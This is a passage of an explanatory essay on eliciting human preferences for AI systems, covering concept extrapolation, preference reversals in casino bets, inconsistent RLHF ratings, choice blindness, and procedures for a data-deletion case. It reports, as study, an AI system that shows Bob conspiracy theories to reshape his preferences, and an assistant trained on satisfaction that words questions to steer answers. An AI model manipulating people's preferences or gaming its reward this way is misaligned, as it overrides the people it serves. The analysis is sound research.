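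Armstrong thinks splintering is a good signal for an AI system to become cautious or ask for feedback. But he distinguishes preferences that a person holds but hasn't fully described from preferences that are underdefined even in the person. More questions can complete the description in the first case, but in the second the system also needs a way to resolve the ambiguity.

His proposed response is concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines as extending a concept beyond its original context. The paper calls this value extrapolation when the concept is a value or a goal. The evidence so far is narrow. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game in which the agent ran past the coin, reports that a proprietary concept extrapolation algorithm solved that problem. But the game's designers already knew they wanted the agent to get the coin. The result shows that a program can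 find the intended extension of a goal when there is one, which is not the difficulty with G.

### Do the questions land on unfamiliar cases?

These examples suggest a general argument against relying on queries:

1. Rival interpretations of a goal agree on familiar cases and diverge on unfamiliar ones.
2. A scheme that asks about disagreements therefore asks mostly about cases that people have little experience of.
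3. People's preferences about such cases come partly from the asking.
4. The answers may therefore create the goal instead of revealing it.

Step 1 is wrong about the first few questions, since H1, H2 and H3 disagree about A, B, C and F, which are all ordinary backups. Step 1 becomes more accurate as the questions continue, because answers about ordinary cases eliminate the readings that get those cases wrong. The remaining readings agree on ordinary cases and can differ only on strange ones.

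Step 2 assumes that cases new to the machine are also new to people. A coin in the middle of a level was new to the CoinRun agent, but any player could have said what to do about it. A soldier could easily recognize a tank in a picture taken under cloud. A machine's hypotheses disagree about cases its training left out, and people often know those cases well. A designer can also have the machine ask only about cases that actually come up, and only when the answer would change what it does, so nobody has to invent an opinion about a backup that doesn't exist.

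That defence weakens if the machine itself creates new situations. Dai worries that AI systems could give people new powers, or put them in new circumstances, faster than their moral ideas can develop. The cases that actually come up would then be unfamiliar to everyone.

### What the gamblers preferred

The third step has the most experimental support. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review from 1995, argues that people often build a preference while answering, particularly when the options are complex or unfamiliar. One of its main examples is an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. One pair of bets, in chips worth 25 cents each, was:

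| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, for 12 chips | 1/12, for 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, for 79 chips | 10/12, for 5 chips | 9 chips |

Gamblers first chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

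Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when setting a price and more on the chances of winning when choosing. In a later study, the reversal rate was 41% when the prizes were money and 24% when they were things like a restaurant dinner or a week's cinema pass. An assistant that learned from the gamblers' choices would therefore infer a different reward function than one that learned from their prices, and there would be no grounds for calling either function wrong.

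The effect extends beyond bets of equal value. In one study, 67% of people choosing between two road safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their figures implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the findings about bets. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments and designed a study to deal with them, but the reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice can therefore make preferences consistent, but an administrator may face a case like G only once and never learn how the other choice would have turned out.

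People's ratings of AI output are steadier than the gambling results might suggest, but some vary widely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of the kind that companies use to train chatbots. When the same person rated how harmful two requests with the same meaning were on a 100-point scale, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

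In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because a routine greeting offers nothing to have a preference about. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, in which a person has real reasons for different answers and the wording or the moment affects which reason matters most. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral chatbot reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. Inattention could explain some of the variation, but people who had passed attention checks also gave inconsistent ratings.

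An experiment on choice blindness comes closer to showing that an answer can turn into a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person praised the substituted reply as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

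Participants couldn't see the two replies side by side at that point, so some may have forgotten which was which. By itself, the result shows people held these preferences weakly. But Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces carried over into their later choices, and swapping their answers about politics shifted their voting intentions.

Dai suspects that human values are like a trained classifier: they make sense within a limited range of situations and produce essentially random judgments outside it. One objection is that people can reason slowly, notice that a gut reaction seems odd, and discount it. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but thinks that both can fail in the same direction, and that some arguments may be extremely persuasive and still wrong. The experiments on gamblers and raters don't test Dai's analogy.

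### When the asker gains from the answer

Asking people about a goal can create one, which isn't always bad. Many people decide what they want for dinner when someone asks. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who run surveys about the value of nature should work "as architects" who build a defensible answer, not as archaeologists who uncover one. The danger depends on whether the asker gains more from one answer than from another.

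Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled an AI system that can change what a person wants. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Showing him one scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. No policy is best by both, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. What the system should do depends on which Bob counts:

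| The system serves | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | shows him conspiracy theories, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob as he is at the end | shows him conspiracy theories, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob as he is at the start | leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist, in which case it keeps him one |
| every Bob that could exist | does nothing |

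With a three-step plan, the first row gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist produces a net gain. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the mathematics can't show which preferences are legitimate. The same numbers could describe a pupil who dislikes music at first but comes to like it because a teacher persists, and that influence seems welcome.

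An assistant that learns from the administrator's satisfaction could have a similar incentive. If "delete" ends the conversation sooner and frees more space, training could favour the wording that mentions the promise to customers. Choosing questions by information gain wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant's uncertainty falls just as much when the administrator forms a preference while answering as when they report one they already had.

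Time spent with AI changes some preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared people who talked with an AI system every day for four weeks. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who would rather discuss personal issues with AI than with a human rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned to other topics, it went from 20.2% to 19.0%. Participants had whole conversations, so the study doesn't show how much a single clarifying question can change preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should measure such effects, including the long-term influence of the questions, but doesn't present a complete method.

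### What an assistant could do about G

The assistant could ask how the administrator wants such cases decided. For example, the administrator may be unsure whether to delete G but know that the legal department should decide when an old backup might be evidence. This approach assumes that people's views about procedure are more settled than their views about the case. Armstrong is fairly hopeful about this because he thinks most people have some rules for extending their values to new situations, and that a system needs to handle only the ambiguities it encounters.

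But a procedure can be disputed too. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. She had told the assistant how to handle such requests, but not whether she would keep the authority to change that instruction. The support for asking about procedure comes from arguments and examples, not from trials with AI assistants.

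The assistant could also give the person time to think, by explaining what is at stake, presenting the arguments for both sides and coming back the next day. This works if careful thought leads the person to the same answer whichever side comes first. Slovic describes a similar worry that the philosopher Douglas MacLean had about doctors who help patients choose a treatment. In MacLean's view, if a doctor's explanation partly forms the patient's preference, the doctor has to help form it consciously and without dominating the patient. He offered no simple guidelines for doing so.

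People can form preferences with help. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people what they wanted in a sweater, one feature at a time. Everyone was unsure about at least one feature and asked for examples or an explanation. They could then state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study didn't check whether different examples would have led to different preferences, so it doesn't show whether people learned what they already wanted or had their preferences shaped by the help.

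Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers, who could form some preferences only after seeing examples or explanations. No model led customers to the right item more than 56% of the time in any of three product areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it got every preference at the start and 27.6% when it had to help the customer form them. The models did poorly even though each simulated customer had a fixed ideal item.

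The assistant could also leave the matter open and choose an action that it can reverse, such as encrypting G and locking it away for a year in case the former employee sues. This assumes that waiting does little harm and that someone will be better placed to decide later. But each extra day of waiting further breaks the promise to the customers.

Carroll and colleagues turned this kind of caution into a rule, which allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

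EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every possible set of preferences θ.

EU_θ is the expected reward according to θ. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. The rule also needs a clear definition of doing nothing. If the storage system automatically deletes backups after 120 days, an assistant that does nothing about G has still chosen deletion, but at a later date.

Asking several people helps if each has a settled view, or if the effects of wording and mood cancel out. These effects may not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people whose harm ratings were less consistent also gave lower ratings, by about 13 points on average, and that removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Nobody has shown that a model trained on the remaining ratings would be better. Consistent people may also understand the question differently. For example,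 one person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting.

The answers are more useful if the assistant varies the wording. Suppose it asks ten administrators about G, giving five the question about the promise and five the question about the evidence. If the first five say "delete" and the others say "keep", a majority vote would mostly measure how many people got each question. If both groups split in about the same way, wording is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, and the company has to resolve it among its staff.
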